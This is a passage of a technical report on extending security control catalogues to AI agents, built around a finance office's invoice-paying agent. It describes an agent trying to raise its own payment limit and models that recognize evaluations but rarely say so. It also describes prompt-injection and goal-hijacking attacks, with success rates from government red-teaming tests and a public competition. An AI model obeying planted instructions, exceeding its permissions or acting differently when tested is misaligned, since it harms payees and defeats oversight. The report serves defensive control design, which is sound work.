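The omission leaves two kinds of change uncontrolled. The first is a change to the agent, because a token identifies the agent and its rights but not its model version, instructions or tool descriptions. If the vendor replaces the model at noon, a token from that morning remains valid and all six exact properties still hold, even if the new model is easier to fool. The second is a change to the permission service. If somebody adds "edit supplier" to the calls that the payment right allows, P6 will let the agent make that call. Patil's design assumes that the service is trustworthy, and an office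 needs CM-3 and CM-5 to justify that assumption.

The office could put an identifier for the agent's approved configuration in each token and have the service refuse the token if the running agent no longer matches that configuration. This would detect a changed prompt or tool description, but not a new model released under an old version identifier.

### NIST's work on agent identity

Intelligence official Doug Cossa said the federal government has no shared way to identify agents across agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST in March that the identity systems agents rely on were still maturing.

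In their February concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose a project to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents, using commercial products, and to publish a practical guide. It would cover identifying agents, granting rights, linking agents to users, and logging what they do. They also want to track where prompts and data come from, so that a system can consider the source when deciding whether to allow an action. This is the most promising part for the finance office, because a payment system could then treat bank details from an email differently from those on the supplier file.

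The project would start with agents that an organisation runs itself and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would help with the office's own agent but not with a supplier's agent that sends it invoices. The paper names NIST guidelines on zero trust, digital identity and tokens as relevant but doesn't mention SP 800-53, so someone will have to work out which of its controls the eventual guide helps to meet.

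The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Fisher drew on them in the August post and promised a second post on principles for durable agent design. NIST published that second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on 27 October. Like the advice in a control's discussion section, the tenets bind an agency only if it writes them into its own controls.

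Standards groups are working on the same problems. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes sessions on agent identity and delegation at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan asks what identifying an agent means for the person it acts for. If every token contained Dana's name, each outside service the agent called would learn who runs accounts payable, which would help anyone planning to impersonate her. The office could instead put a code in the token and keep the matching name in its own records.

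## How other bodies extend control catalogues to agents

While NIST works on its overlays for AI, several other bodies have published rules and advice that apply to agents. Some of these may appear in a finance office's contracts well before NIST finishes. Each body had to decide how much of an existing catalogue to keep.

### Four ways to extend a catalogue

The approach that takes the least work is to keep a catalogue's text and reinterpret it for agents. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, maintains a catalogue of 153 safeguards grouped under 18 controls. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) interprets those safeguards for the part of a system where an agent plans its work and calls tools. It identifies where the existing safeguards still apply and where new patterns are needed.

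Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* treats an agent's identity as privileged access under CIS Control 5, which covers accounts. One of the control's safeguards has administrators read their email from an ordinary account. By the same logic, an account that can pay invoices shouldn't open emails from strangers, so the finance office would have to split its agent in two. But the safeguard mentions only administrators, so an office that rejects this reading can still pass an assessment.

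Filling in a control's blanks, or parameters, gives an assessor something more specific to check. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* sets values for blanks in SP 800-53 so that cloud providers don't each choose their own. It covers AC-6(1), which requires an organisation to authorise chosen individuals and roles to use chosen security functions. FedRAMP wrote its values for cloud services in general, but the finance office could complete the same control for its agent. It could name two staff roles, leave out every agent account, and list the payment limit as a security function. If an assessor found an agent account that could change the limit, the office would fail the control. This method works only where a control has a suitable blank, and AC-6 itself has none.

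An enhancement can add a requirement that an organisation could not add by filling in a control's blanks. SI-2(7), which NIST added in Release 5.2.0, requires an organisation to find the underlying causes of failures and act on them. It applies to any software, and NIST has not yet added an enhancement specifically for agents. Adding one need not take years, since NIST published Release 5.2.0 less than three months after the executive order that prompted it.

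The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, wrote new controls for AI. Its AI Controls Matrix builds on an older matrix for cloud services and adds a domain on model security.

| Method | Effort | Reuse of existing assessments | What an assessor can then check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpret a control | Low, since one body can publish guidance | Full on paper | Only the old statement |
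| Set a parameter | Low, since an organisation can do it alone | Most, except evidence about the old value | Whether the system matches the new value |
| Add an enhancement | Moderate, with public comment and a new assessment procedure | The base control's assessment still counts | New statements alongside the old ones |
| Write a new control | High, with decisions about baselines and training for assessors | Little or none | A full set of statements written for agents |

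Reinterpreting a control allows less reuse of past assessments than it seems to. An assessor who checked the office's privileged accounts last year, before anyone counted agents among them, may never have looked at an agent. The office could still keep using the old report, with the control marked "satisfied". Setting a parameter is usually better, because someone then has to check the control again against the new value.

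### Four published extensions

The first edition of CSA's AI Controls Matrix, from July 2025, contains 243 control objectives in 18 domains, compared with 197 in 17 domains in its Cloud Controls Matrix. CSA also assigns responsibility for each objective among parties such as the cloud provider, the model provider, the application provider and the customer. An office that rents its model and runs everything else could use these assignments to see which objectives it can't leave to the vendor. The edition covers AI services broadly, including agents as one type of application.

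ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by two international standards bodies, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation. An organisation must meet all the main clauses, which cover matters such as leadership, risk assessment and internal audit. It must also compare its own controls with the 38 in Annex A and justify any it leaves out. The Annex A controls are broad. For example, A.6.2.8 lets an organisation decide when to keep event logs, as long as it keeps them while the AI system is in use. A.6.2.8 doesn't list the fields a log must contain, as AU-3 does, so an office could satisfy it with a log that has too little detail to explain a theft.

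Accredited bodies certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers only the management system within a stated scope. An office could hold a valid certificate and still have an agent that follows hidden instructions to pay a thief. The certificate would be evidence that the office has a process for finding and correcting such faults, but it would not show how often the agent obeys hidden instructions.

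The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, has a 2026 list of ten risks for agents, including goal hijacking, misuse of tools, poisoned memory and rogue agents. An organisation can't pass or fail a risk, so users have to attach their own controls. The vendor LatticeFlow attaches 41 controls in its version of the list, *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*. OWASP also released an Agent Control Standard on 1 September 2026.

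ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security managers, published *Cybersecurity Recommendations for Securing AI Agents* in 2026. The document contains a set of controls, a checklist of secure default settings, and a guide to classifying and handling data. The data guide is relevant to the invoice agent, which reads both suppliers' bank details and emails from anyone who has its address.

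| Document | Size | Unit of requirement | Treatment of agents | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix | 243 objectives in 18 domains | Control objective | One type of AI application | CSA's STAR for AI registry, which began with self-assessments and a higher level that also draws on ISO/IEC 42001 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Main clauses and 38 annexed controls | Management requirement or annexed control | No separate treatment | Accredited bodies certify organisations |
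| OWASP's list for agents | Ten risks | Risk | Entirely about agents | None |
| ISACA's recommendations | Controls, a checklist and a data guide | Recommended control or checklist item | Entirely about agents | None for organisations, though ISACA certifies people in AI audit and security |

Neither of the two documents devoted to agents has a certification scheme, and the two that do have one cover agents the least. This is because a certification scheme needs a text that stays the same long enough to train auditors and compare their results, and ideas about agent security still change within a year. An agency that asks a supplier for proof of agent security will probably receive an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so it should also ask for test results.

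### An outcome and a control

NIST, NSA and CISA tied the October key practices on agent incidents to the Cybersecurity Framework rather than to SP 800-53. They sorted the ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices build on NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61r3, which is a profile of the framework for incident response teams, as Nelson explained in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

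NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a cybersecurity incident, which targets a system or its information, from a control incident, in which the AI system itself causes the problem, possibly without breaking into anything. One of their examples of a control incident is an unauthorised financial transaction. An office whose response plan covers only break-ins might have no instructions for dealing with an agent that pays valid invoices twice. They also define near misses, which would include a case where the agent tried to raise its own payment limit and the payment system blocked the change.

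Under Practice 1.1, organisations give an agent access only to the information, systems and tools its tasks require. The practice refers to PR.AA-05, a Cybersecurity Framework outcome that organisations achieve by defining access permissions in a policy, managing, enforcing and reviewing them, and following least privilege and separation of duties.

AC-6(1) covers part of the same ground in SP 800-53. The finance office's completed version might include this:

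> Authorize access for the payment security officer to the payment limit, the supplier-file rule and the logging settings.

An assessor can get a list from the payment system of every account that can change those three things. If the list contains the invoice agent as well as the payment security officer, the office fails. PR.AA-05 doesn't identify the functions that need protection or the people who may use them. The office could therefore point to its policy, its permission checks and last year's review, and reasonably report good progress, but it might not notice the agent's extra right.

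A company that uses the CIS safeguards, ISO's controls or its own list can work towards the outcome in PR.AA-05 without adopting SP 800-53. PR.AA-05 also covers far more than AC-6(1), which restricts only access to security functions and so would allow an agent to read every supplier's file.

The references can also link practices to outcomes only loosely. Practice 1.2 limits communication between agents, practice 1.4 restricts hidden channels, including ones for copying a model's weights, and practice 1.5 limits network access. All three refer to PR.IR-01, which is about protecting networks and environments from unauthorised access and use. A company that reports PR.IR-01 as achieved may therefore have followed all three practices or only added a firewall.

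### Reading a crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table of links like these, matching the items of one framework to those of another. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) matches 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. It is meant to help an organisation find controls for a particular risk, spot gaps in its coverage, and turn OWASP's advice into a working programme. It grew quickly from Guilherme Junior's earlier version, which had 41 vulnerabilities from three lists, 67 mapping files and a stated 20 frameworks.

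With the crosswalk, a supplier that has to satisfy a European bank, a US agency and its own ISO auditor can look up one risk and find the relevant part of each framework, instead of having to read all three.

Each file in the earlier version lists which controls in a framework "address" a vulnerability, which can mean that they prevent it, limit it, detect it, or make somebody think about it. The difference matters in the file that matches OWASP's agent risks to ISO/IEC 42001, because every risk there has an entry for A.5.2, which covers impact assessments.

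The row for goal hijacking pairs an OWASP attack with an ISO requirement. In the attack, someone redirects an agent by planting instructions or false information in what it reads. The ISO requirement, A.5.2, is that an organisation have a process for assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and societies over its life cycle. The two are connected because a hijacked agent could harm people, for example by leaving suppliers unpaid if it handles invoices.

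The row shows that people who know the subject consider an impact assessment relevant to hijacking, which is a useful prompt for an office that has never considered the attack. It doesn't show that the assessment prevents hijacking, since a document can't block a payment. An office could also meet A.5.2 with a careful study of errors and job losses that never mentions hidden instructions, because the ISO text doesn't require it to consider that attack. A.5.2 appears beside all ten agent risks, so its presence in a row doesn't help an office choose what to do about any one of them.

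A crosswalk can specify how the items it matches are related. Under the method in NIST's report IR 8477, one item may equal another, fall within it, contain it, overlap with it, or have no relationship to it. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) GovRAMP Crosswalk Mapping* (2026) uses this method to compare its own catalogue with the rules of GovRAMP, a cloud security programme for state and local governments. It matches AC-1, the access policy control, to two of its own controls, GOV-02 and GOV-03, labels both matches "intersects with", and gives the GOV-02 match a strength of 5.

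That label shows that meeting GOV-02 doesn't guarantee meeting all of AC-1, which a link alone would not make clear. The strength is still a judgement, and it measures how far two texts overlap, not how well either protects a system. A match can also be wrong, as with the mislabelled insider threat control in Patil's SentinelAgent mapping.

Scores need the same caution. Guilherme Junior's version comes with a web tool in which a user selects the frameworks their organisation implements and sees its gaps within a minute. A score based on framework names can't reflect whether the finance office set its payment limit at $5,000 or $500,000. The tool also accepts security test results, which are better evidence, and the project includes 50 test cases for the agent risks. An office with only one day for this work would learn more from running a few of these tests than from completing the tool's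 coverage report.

### Do agents need new controls?

According to S2i2's *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own*, the central principle of recent guidance from several governments is that AI security belongs within established cybersecurity frameworks. The case for keeping existing controls is that agents run on ordinary hardware and software and communicate over ordinary networks, so attackers can use ordinary methods against them. A blog post by the consultancy dig8ital claims that existing controls already cover about 80% of agent risk. That figure is hard to take seriously because nobody has a complete list of agent risks. Even if it were right, most of the losses could come from the other 20%.

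Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that traditional measures and governance frameworks may no longer be enough for agents, which can act against the systems they run on. They interviewed more than 20 leaders and specialists and held a workshop to rank priorities. Permission frameworks for agents ranked third in importance, and a risk management framework for agents ranked tenth in importance and fourth in cost-effectiveness. Some contributors disclose that they work for companies that sell agent oversight or security testing, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The rankings are good evidence of what this group wants built, but they don't show whether SP 800-53 would already be enough for agents if its blanks were filled in well.

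The two sides are partly addressing different questions, because a framework can be the right place for a control that it doesn't yet contain. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), an official copy of the guidance S2i2 describes, itself calls for controls against risks specific to agents. The eight technical practices from October that refer to the Cybersecurity Framework fit the first view, while practice 1.3, on giving an agent clear instructions about its task and limits, has no reference. Each gap therefore has to be argued separately.

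Stopping an agent midway through a task may be a gap in existing controls. Kale (2026), in *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance*, expects organisations using agents to have some controls already, such as human approval for high-impact actions, logs and role-based access. None of these three stops a running agent. Approval comes before an action, a log entry records it, and the agent's role stays the same throughout. Practice 1.7 from October addresses this gap with mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity", but it is voluntary advice.

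Suppose a clerk discovers that a supplier has been billing for goods that never arrived, and the clerk wants the invoice agent stopped at once. SP 800-53 includes controls that can help.

| What a safe stop needs | Closest existing control | Baselines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run ends on command | AC-12, ending sessions | Moderate and high | How quickly it ends |
| The agent loses its rights | AC-3(8), revoking access | None | When the revocation takes effect |
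| Staff can choose a milder response | SI-4(7), automatic response to suspicious events | None | Which actions count as mild |
| A serious violation shuts everything down | IR-4(5), disabling the system | None | Which violations qualify |
| Unfinished work stays in order | CP-10(2), recovering transactions | Moderate and high | Tasks that involve several systems |
| Helper agents stop too | No control mentions this | None | All of it |

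AC-12, which is already in the office's moderate baseline, is the strongest argument for reading the catalogue carefully. It requires a system to end a user's session automatically after events the organisation chooses, and NIST's discussion includes sessions started by a process acting for a user. The office could list "a stop order from accounts payable" as such an event. An assessor could then start an invoice on a copy of the system, give the order after the sixth tool call, and check that no seventh follows.

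Milder responses also matter. Anthony (2026), in *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*, reports that the software company ServiceNow presents containment as a graduated response that depends on the risk, the agent's permissions and the business process it supports. ServiceNow is selling its own products, but the point applies to the finance office, where staff might first switch the agent to the no-payments mode it uses when logging fails, and end the run only if that isn't enough. SI-4(7) allows this, because under it the organisation chooses the "least-disruptive actions" that would end the suspicious activity.

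AC-12 has no blank for how fast a session must end, and at the agent's normal rate a one-minute delay lets through about four more payments. NIST's discussion also exempts processes that a user sets up to continue after the session ends. That exemption suits an overnight backup, but it also fits an agent that somebody starts in the background, or a second agent to which the first has handed part of the job. The office can address both points in its own version of the control, but the published text does not require it to.

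The harder problem is work that a stopped agent leaves half done. The order to stop might arrive just after the payment system accepts a payment of $4,180 and just before the agent's software marks the email as handled. CP-10(2) makes each database recover its own transactions, but that doesn't help here because both databases are intact. One contains a completed payment and the other an unread invoice. When the office restarts the agent, it finds the invoice and may pay it again, unless the payment system rejects a second payment against the same order. SC-24 seems more relevant because it requires a system to fail into a known state, but it is only in the high baseline, and a stop that works as designed isn't obviously a failure.

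A clerk called away at the same moment would remember sending the payment, or at least know to check. The catalogue's controls on sessions and transactions could rely on that without stating it. For the invoice agent, a control has to explicitly require a record of which steps the task had completed and a check of that record before the restart.

The existing controls cover the stop command, as the people who trust them argue, but not the task it interrupts. This gap is small enough to address with an enhancement to AC-12 that covers helper agents, a time limit and unfinished work. A separate control would make assessors redo their work on the part that AC-12 already handles well.

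## Writing control statements for agents that can be tested

If NIST added an enhancement to AC-12 that required organisations to "stop agents promptly and safely", two assessors could watch the same shutdown and disagree about whether it was prompt, and neither could prove the other wrong. Engineers who write spacecraft requirements face the same problem, and their rules also work well for security controls.

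### The parts of a testable statement

Take the sentence "Agent payments should be monitored". In NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for engineers, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a goal, so by NASA's conventions this sentence requires nothing. It also leaves out who does the monitoring, what they look for and how soon they act. A testable version might read:

> When the payment system refuses three requests from either invoice agent within an hour, it shall alert the duty officer within five minutes and record the alert in its log.

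| Part | In this statement | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Named actor | The payment system | Everyone assumes that somebody else is watching |
| Observable event | A refused payment request | The assessor has nothing to count |
| Threshold | Three within an hour | An alert after 500 refusals would pass |
| Scope | Both invoice agents | The office covers the domestic agent and forgets the foreign one |
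| Time limit | Five minutes | An alert a month later would pass |
| Source of evidence | The payment system's log | The assessor relies on the duty officer's memory |

An assessor can test this on a copy of the system by submitting three forbidden payments and looking at the clock.

NASA would still object that the sentence contains two duties, sending an alert and recording it. LSU's course module *Writing Requirements* (2022) likewise limits each requirement to one aspect, and teaches students to write down a reason for each requirement and a preliminary way to verify it. Writing down a way to verify the requirement is the most useful of these habits for security controls, because a writer who can't think of a test discovers the problem while the wording is still easy to change.

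Control statements that are each well written can still form a poor set. For example, the alert above is testable, but a thief whose payments all go through will never trigger it. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), an international standard on requirements, has separate clauses on the characteristics of individual requirements and of sets of requirements.

The choice of actor in a control statement matters more for an agent than for most systems. NASA separates requirements on people from requirements on products, and control statements for agents also need to separate the model from the software around it. An assessor can check "the payment system shall reject payments to unlisted accounts" with a few requests, but needs thousands of trials to learn how reliably the model follows "the agent shall pay only listed accounts".

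### An audit of three standards

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) audited three US standards line by line, looking for security problems that would remain in an organisation that followed each standard to the letter. The standards were the IRS's rules for tax data, the payment card industry's rules (PCI DSS), and one of the electric grid's reliability standards (NERC CIP 007-6).

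All six researchers independently audited the IRS document, and smaller groups audited the other two. They dropped any issue they couldn't all agree on, then sorted the rest by cause. A "data vulnerability" is an instruction that would expose data if someone followed it. An "under-defined process" lacks details that a secure implementation needs, and an "ambiguous specification" can be read in several ways.

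| Standard | Controls | Issues | Data vulnerability | Under-defined process | Ambiguous specification | Unenforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS | 309 | 81 | 37 | 27 | 14 | 3 |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 46 | 7 | 29 | 10 | 0 |
| NERC | 79 | 21 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 45 | 76 | 24 | 3 |

Missing detail and ambiguity account for 100 of the 148 issues. A better-written sentence could fix many of these without any new technology.

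Four outside experts then assessed 49 of the issues. They confirmed 36 from experience, judged 10 plausible and rejected three. They confirmed 35 of the 40 issues in the IRS and PCI documents but only one of the nine in the NERC standard. The NERC expert, who had helped write the grid standards, pointed out that companion documents supply other protections. The researchers had chosen mostly high-risk issues for the experts, so the share they confirmed doesn't represent the whole list.

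All four experts had seen auditors use such documents as line-by-line checklists. This is a reason to read the standards literally, though doing so may seem unfair to their writers, who expected people to use judgement.

The study bears directly on SP 800-53 because Section 9 of the IRS document, which contains 40 of the document's 81 issues, was adapted from older versions of NIST's catalogue. NIST has since revised the catalogue, partly to remove ambiguity, so the counts don't describe Revision 5. Stevens and colleagues also recommend that each requirement name a responsible person. That recommendation still applies, because Revision 5 took the responsible party out of every control. As a fallback, they suggest that each organisation write a plan that names someone for each requirement. An office using Revision 5 needs either that plan or a name in each of its completed control statements.

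Ten of the PCI issues concern actions without a deadline. For example, the standard required companies to correct flaws found by penetration testers but didn't set a date. One assessor told the researchers that companies often put off repairs, then assign one or two people to them full-time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. If the finance office delayed repairs to its invoice agent in the same way, a flaw found 300 days before the next assessment could affect well over 500,000 invoices.

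### Vague words

NASA lists words that make a requirement impossible to verify, including "appropriate", "adequate", "sufficient" and "when required". Standards often use similar terms. Seven of the 21 NERC issues involve terms such as "when feasible", and the IRS document required a review of access policy after any "significant change" without defining the term. Stevens and colleagues point out that a reviewer could avoid the review by calling every change insignificant.

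NIST's draft overlay recommends vulnerability scans after "significant" changes to a model, so an organization could likewise skip a scan by deciding that a change wasn't significant. The finance office could instead list the changes that require a scan: a new model version, an edit to the instructions, or a new tool. But a list can be too narrow. PCI DSS restricted how "CGI scripts", an old method of running programs on a web server, could access card data, but newer kinds of program could access the same data. Similarly, a list that names only the agent's instructions would miss a changed tool description. Adding "including but not limited to" doesn't help much, since NASA counts "but not limited to" among its ambiguous terms.

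It is safer to define the scope by something a program can check, such as "every file that the agent's software loads". The control then covers new kinds of files without anyone having to predict them.

Conditional requirements can also discourage the safeguards they depend on. Two PCI provisions added audit checks only for companies that had a certain safeguard, such as automated monitoring, so a company could avoid the checks by not having it. Similarly, a rule that "if the office keeps the model's reasoning, staff shall review it weekly" gives the office an incentive to discard it.

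### Appeals to intent

"The agent acts within the user's purpose" is a poor control statement because an assessor can't observe a purpose.

Limiting an agent to certain kinds of action doesn't rule out harm either. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition to hijack agents. The organisers chose harmful actions close to each agent's normal work. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and a planted instruction tells it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. Marking messages as read is part of the assistant's job, and it is harmful here only because the user needed to see that message.

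The competition used a program to check whether the agent had made the forbidden tool call, and a separate judge to score the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack. Attackers had to score above 7 on every criterion, a cut-off the organisers took from experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune on the new data. An office could write a control in the same form, for example by requiring each payment to score at least 7 out of 10 from a judging model for fitting its purpose. Such a control would have a threshold, but the assessor would also have to test the judging model.

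A better approach is to use a record of the purpose that was made before the agent read anything from an outsider. For the invoice agent, that record is the purchase order. The control statement can then be "The payment system accepts only payments that match an order staff approved before the invoice arrived." This leaves little to interpret, though the control can't detect a supplier that never delivers.

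### Loose parameters

SP 800-53A has assessors check that an organisation has filled in each blank in a control, but not whether the value is sensible. For example, an office could fill in a maximum error rate of 5% for an agent that makes 2,000 payments a day. The agent could then make 100 wrong payments a day and still meet the threshold.

NASA suggests asking what is the worst that could happen if a tolerance were doubled or tripled. NASA uses this question to find tolerances that are needlessly tight, but the question also helps find ones that are too loose. Tripling the invoice agent's $5,000 limit would raise its maximum daily loss from $10 million to $30 million, so the $5,000 limit needs a written justification. If nobody has ever received an invoice above $6,000, raising a limit of $50,000 to $100,000 would make no difference to honest work, because the $50,000 limit restrains only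 theft, and does so badly.

A value is harder to inflate when it is tied to a measurement. The office could set the limit so that 99% of last year's invoices fall below it. Staff would then handle the larger invoices, about 20 a day. An assessor could recalculate the limit from the payment records.

### Statements that a document can satisfy

A control statement such as "Establish a process for human oversight of agents" is met once someone has written the process down. The problem is often the verb. In a sample procedure from Ross and Pillitteri's *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2024), the assessor determines whether privileged accounts "are restricted to" certain staff, which requires examining the accounts. The next item is whether people with those accounts "are required to use" non-privileged accounts for ordinary work. A sentence in a policy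 arguably satisfies that item, even if everybody ignores the policy.

A list can have the same weakness. The IRS document required an inventory of devices but did not require anyone to compare it with the devices actually on the network. A rogue machine could stay connected, or even be added to the list as legitimate. A register of approved agents could fail in the same way.

Some duties are paperwork, such as recording why the office chose $5,000. For any other duty, the control statement should name an effect on the running system, with the document as supporting evidence.

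### How many trials are enough

Some requirements have to concern how often a model fails. Suppose each test invoice has the same probability *p* of producing a wrong payment, independently of the others. The chance of *n* correct results in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If that chance is at most 5%, an agent that fails at rate *p* or higher would rarely get through, so a clean run rules out such rates at 95% confidence. Solving for *n* gives:

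*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For small rates, this is close to three divided by *p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Equivalent in live work | Wrong payments at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | About 4 hours of a 24-hour day | 20 a day |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1.5 days | 2 a day |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 15 days | 1 every 5 days |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 150 days | 1 every 50 days |

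An agent can therefore pass 2,995 trials without an error and still make nearly two wrong payments a day. If the office's limit is 0.1% and the assessor has run only 50 trials, the right finding is "other than satisfied" because there is too little evidence, even if the agent made no errors.

The 95% means that an agent at the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. That protection disappears if the office repeats a failed test on fresh invoices until the agent passes. An agent that errs once in 1,000 invoices has a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The control should therefore require staff to keep the results of every run.

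Requiring a perfect score can also fail good agents. An agent that errs on one invoice in 10,000 has a tenth of the allowed error rate, yet it would make at least one error in 2,995 invoices about a quarter of the time. The office can fix this with a longer test that allows a few errors. If it runs 7,750 invoices and allows up to three errors, an agent at the 0.1% limit still passes only about 5% of the time, while the better agent passes 99% of the time. The longer test needs about four days' worth of invoices instead of one and a half.

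All of this assumes that the test invoices resemble the live ones. Running one invoice 2,995 times would mainly show how consistently the agent handles that invoice. A random sample of invoices from the past 90 days is much better, but one drawn in July would miss the rush at the end of the federal fiscal year.

### Attackers don't send random invoices

An attacker looks for the one wording that works, so the average failure rate on ordinary invoices gives almost no information about attacks. Tests with hostile invoices help, but their results depend heavily on who wrote the attacks.

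*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes January 2025 tests by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on agents running an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in which an agent encounters planted instructions while doing legitimate work. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then wrote attacks specifically for this model, using some of the simulated workplace tasks, and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging settings.

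An assessor who stopped after the known attacks would have underestimated the rate by a factor of seven. Both tests used the same model and settings.

Repeated attempts also help attackers. Across five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious script or emailing out a login code, the average attack success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. Some tasks were much harder to hijack than others, which kept the average below the nearly 100% expected if every attempt had an independent 57% chance. This variation is a good reason to report each kind of harm separately. A single average could hide the fact that an agent often changes bank accounts if the same agent never sends stray emails.

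The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe provides newer measurements on a much larger scale. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates can't be compared directly with the 81%, because CAISI measured its best attack, whereas the competition counted every attempt, including those by beginners. Attackers also had to hide the hijacking from the user, but they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages a real thief usually wouldn't have. Vendors have since released newer models, so the rates don't describe the agents an office would buy today.

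Even a 0.5% attack success rate is worrying for an agent with a public email address. At that rate, one attempt in 200 succeeds on average. An attacker could make 200 attempts within a month by sending seven emails a day, which nobody would notice among 2,000 daily invoices.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. An assessor who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak models will therefore overestimate its security. The control should require some attacks written for the version under test.

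It's hard to be more precise than that because there is no settled specification for this kind of testing. In the survey by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked writing one as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security. Until one exists, a developer could meet a control that requires only "adversarial testing" by running ten old attacks in an afternoon.

### Updates and models that suspect a test

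The 7,750 results apply only to the model version that produced them, so after an update the office can't combine them with results from the new version. Any requirement on behaviour therefore needs to state that its evidence expires when the model, instructions or tools change.

The model may also behave differently in a test than in live work. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This suspicion is harmless if the model acts the same way regardless, but it is less clear whether it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked such awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts but gave little indication of how the choices changed.

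A model's output does not reliably show whether it has recognized an evaluation. In earlier UK tests reported in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

An assessor of the invoice agent should therefore avoid obvious test data, such as a supplier called "Test Company" or an invoice for exactly $5,001. A better method is to mix hostile invoices into the normal queue and have the payment system hold any payments they produce. The agent then sees the same accounts, tools and workload as usual. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a planted instruction may itself look like a test.

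### Three rewritten controls

The weak and rewritten statements below are invented illustrations for the invoice agent. None comes from NIST or another standards body.

**Logging.** The weak version is "Log agent activity as appropriate to support investigations". A log of accounts and amounts would satisfy it.

> a. The software around the model shall send the log server a record of every tool call by either invoice agent, including refused calls, within five seconds.
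> b. Each record shall have a value in every field of the office's record format.
> c. The payment system shall reject any payment request whose record the log server has not confirmed.
> d. An investigator using the log shall identify within one hour the texts that led to any payment from the past year.

| Determination statement | Test |
|---|---|
| Every tool call has a record | Compare one full day of calls in the mail, order and payment servers' own logs with the log server's records |
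| Records arrive within five seconds | Compare the time stamps in the two sets of logs |
| No field is empty | Run a program over the day's records |
| The payment system rejects unrecorded payments | Disconnect the log server from a copy of the system and submit an invoice |
| An investigator can identify the texts within an hour | Pick 20 payments at random and time someone who hasn't seen them before |

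The first test covers all 24,000 calls because a program can compare them as easily as 50. Stevens and colleagues criticised PCI DSS for letting assessors search only a sample of components for stray card data when software could search them all. A person has to trace each payment, so the last test uses a sample. If all 20 traces succeed, that rules out only failure rates above about 14%.

The weak version of the change control statement is "Review and test significant changes to the agent". A wrong payment here is one whose supplier, amount or account differs from what staff finally decided on.

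> a. The release program shall switch to a new model version, or a new copy of any file the agent's software loads, only after the head of accounts payable and the payment security officer have signed the complete set.
> b. Before they sign, the test team shall run the set on 7,750 invoices drawn at random from the past 90 days and on 300 hostile invoices, at least 100 of them written for this version.
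> c. The test team shall keep the results of every run.
> d. The release program shall reject the set if the agent requests more than three wrong payments on the past invoices or follows any planted instruction.
> e. The agent's software shall stop payments within one minute if the model version in the vendor's reply differs from the signed one.

| Determination statement | Test |
|---|---|
| Only fully signed sets go live | On a copy, change one word of a tool description and try to release it with one signature |
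| The live set matches the signed set | Compare the hashes of the live files and the model version in the latest reply with the signed record |
| The team tested the final set on the required invoices | Check the hashes in the test record, repeat the random draw and count the new attacks |
| The team kept every run | Compare its records with the vendor's usage records for that model version |
| The results meet the limits | Recount errors from the agent's payment requests, not from the team's summary |
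| Payments stop within a minute | Give the copy a reply that names a different version and time the stop |

The vendor's usage records are included to show whether a team repeated the test until it got a clean run. If all 300 tests with the hostile invoices came back clean, that would rule out a success rate above 1% for similar attacks, but a more skilled attacker could succeed more often.

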